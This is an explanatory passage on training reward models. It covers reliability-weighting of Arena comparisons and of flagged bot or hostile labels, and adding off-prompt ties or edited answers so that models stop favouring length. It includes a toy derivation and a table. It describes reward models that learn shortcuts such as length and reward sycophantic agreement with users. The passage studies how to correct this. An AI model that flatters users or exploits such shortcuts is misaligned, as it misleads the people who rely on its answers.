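The training data were 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors judge chatbots against each other. The trusted set had 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Without weights, the loss on new comparisons from the same domain was 0.663, hardly better than a coin toss (0.693). With weights, it fell to 0.557, and the typical probability the model assigned to the right response rose from 52% to 57%.

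When Driss and colleagues mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, the loss on expert prompts rose, especially when there were few human comparisons to outweigh them. Learned weights reversed this increase in almost every case.

Adding a second source of labels did not help by itself either. The researchers combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. Without weights, the mixture did better than the Gemini labels alone but no better than the human labels alone. When the method weighted examples by their estimated reliability, the mixture did better than either source alone.

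Weighting the less useful examples worked better than deleting them. On the same domain, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, while the best deletion method reached 0.619. When the deletion methods kept only a small share of the data, the remaining comparisons increasingly favored the longer response. Driss and colleagues think this taught the model to use length as a shortcut, which would explain why its loss rose so sharply. A filter that looks sensible can introduce its own bias, as also happened with the steering examples that Bodin and colleagues ranked.

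Weights learned with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters also lowered the loss of models with up to 7 billion, so the weights are not tied to one model. But they adapt the reward model to a domain that the team has already chosen and sampled, and the test examples came from that domain. The experiments therefore show specialization and do not show better performance in domains outside the trusted set.

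### Responses written for other prompts

Developers can also add comparisons solely to break a confound. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) lists length and sycophancy among the features that mislead reward models, and distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of such features from methods that strengthen the features that should count.

*RRM* (2024) tries to weaken the influence of artifacts that do not depend on the prompt, such as length or formatting. It argues that ordinary training cannot separate these artifacts from qualities that do depend on the prompt, so it adds responses written for other prompts. For example, a long, well-formatted essay about Rome is a bad answer to a question about tax. The paper reports that the added pairs improve both the accuracy of the reward model and the language models trained with it.

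*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models to rely more on the attributes that determine an answer's quality. It separates these from attributes that merely accompany quality, then uses a language model to generate new answers in which the attributes that determine quality change. For example, an edit might introduce a factual error but keep the length and tone the same. The original is then preferred over the edited copy for a reason other than length.

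To see how such pairs work, suppose the preferred response in every original pair exceeds the other by 1 in both quality and length. The score is $u$ times quality plus $v$ times length, and both features have noise with variance $\tau^2$. Least squares replaces the usual loss, with a target gap of 1 for a preference and 0 for a tie. Fitting the original pairs alone gives $u = v$.

Now take a pair, move both responses to an unrelated prompt, and mark them as a tie. Neither response answers the new prompt, but one is still longer. If such ties make up a share $m$ of the dataset, training minimizes

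$$(1-m)(1-u-v)^2 + m\,v^2 + \tau^2(u^2+v^2)$$

and setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{v}{u} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + m}$$

The table compares this with two other kinds of added pair, for $m = \tau^2 = 0.5$. In the second row, each pair contrasts a relevant response with a response to another prompt, and both are equally likely to be long or short.

| Other half of the dataset | Weight on length, relative to quality | Angle from quality |
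|---|---|---|
| More of the original pairs | 1 | 45° |
| A relevant response beats one from another prompt | 0.67 | 34° |
| Both responses come from another prompt and tie | 0.50 | 27° |
| The responses differ only in quality | 0.33 | 18° |

Every label in these added pairs is correct. Responses from other prompts help because they stop length from predicting the label, though they may look like random junk. Adding the same responses with arbitrary labels would only dilute the data.

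The second row is probably too optimistic for a real reward model. Off-topic responses are easy to spot, and once relevance alone produces a score gap of 5, the logistic loss gives the pair less than 1% of its maximum influence. The pair then does little to reduce the weight on length. A pair labeled as a tie keeps its influence, because any gap between the two scores raises the loss.

*RRM* suggests matching the artifacts of the two responses in future work. This would help if the relevant responses were usually longer, because without matching, the added pairs would reinforce the confound. But matching the lengths exactly would also remove the pairs in which a short response beats a long one, and in the toy model the entire benefit comes from those pairs.

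Each method has a weakness. Transplanted ties teach the model to ignore clear writing as well as length, because neither depends on the prompt. Edited answers cover only the attributes that someone thought to change, and Joshi and He's experiments showed that narrow edits can make a model worse on other kinds of examples. Sycophancy is hard to correct with transplanted pairs because it depends on the prompt. A reply that agrees with one user's opinion no longer flatters anyone when it appears under another user's question, so the pair contains no counterexample to flattery. A counterexample requires a comparison in which the correct answer contradicts the user and is preferred.
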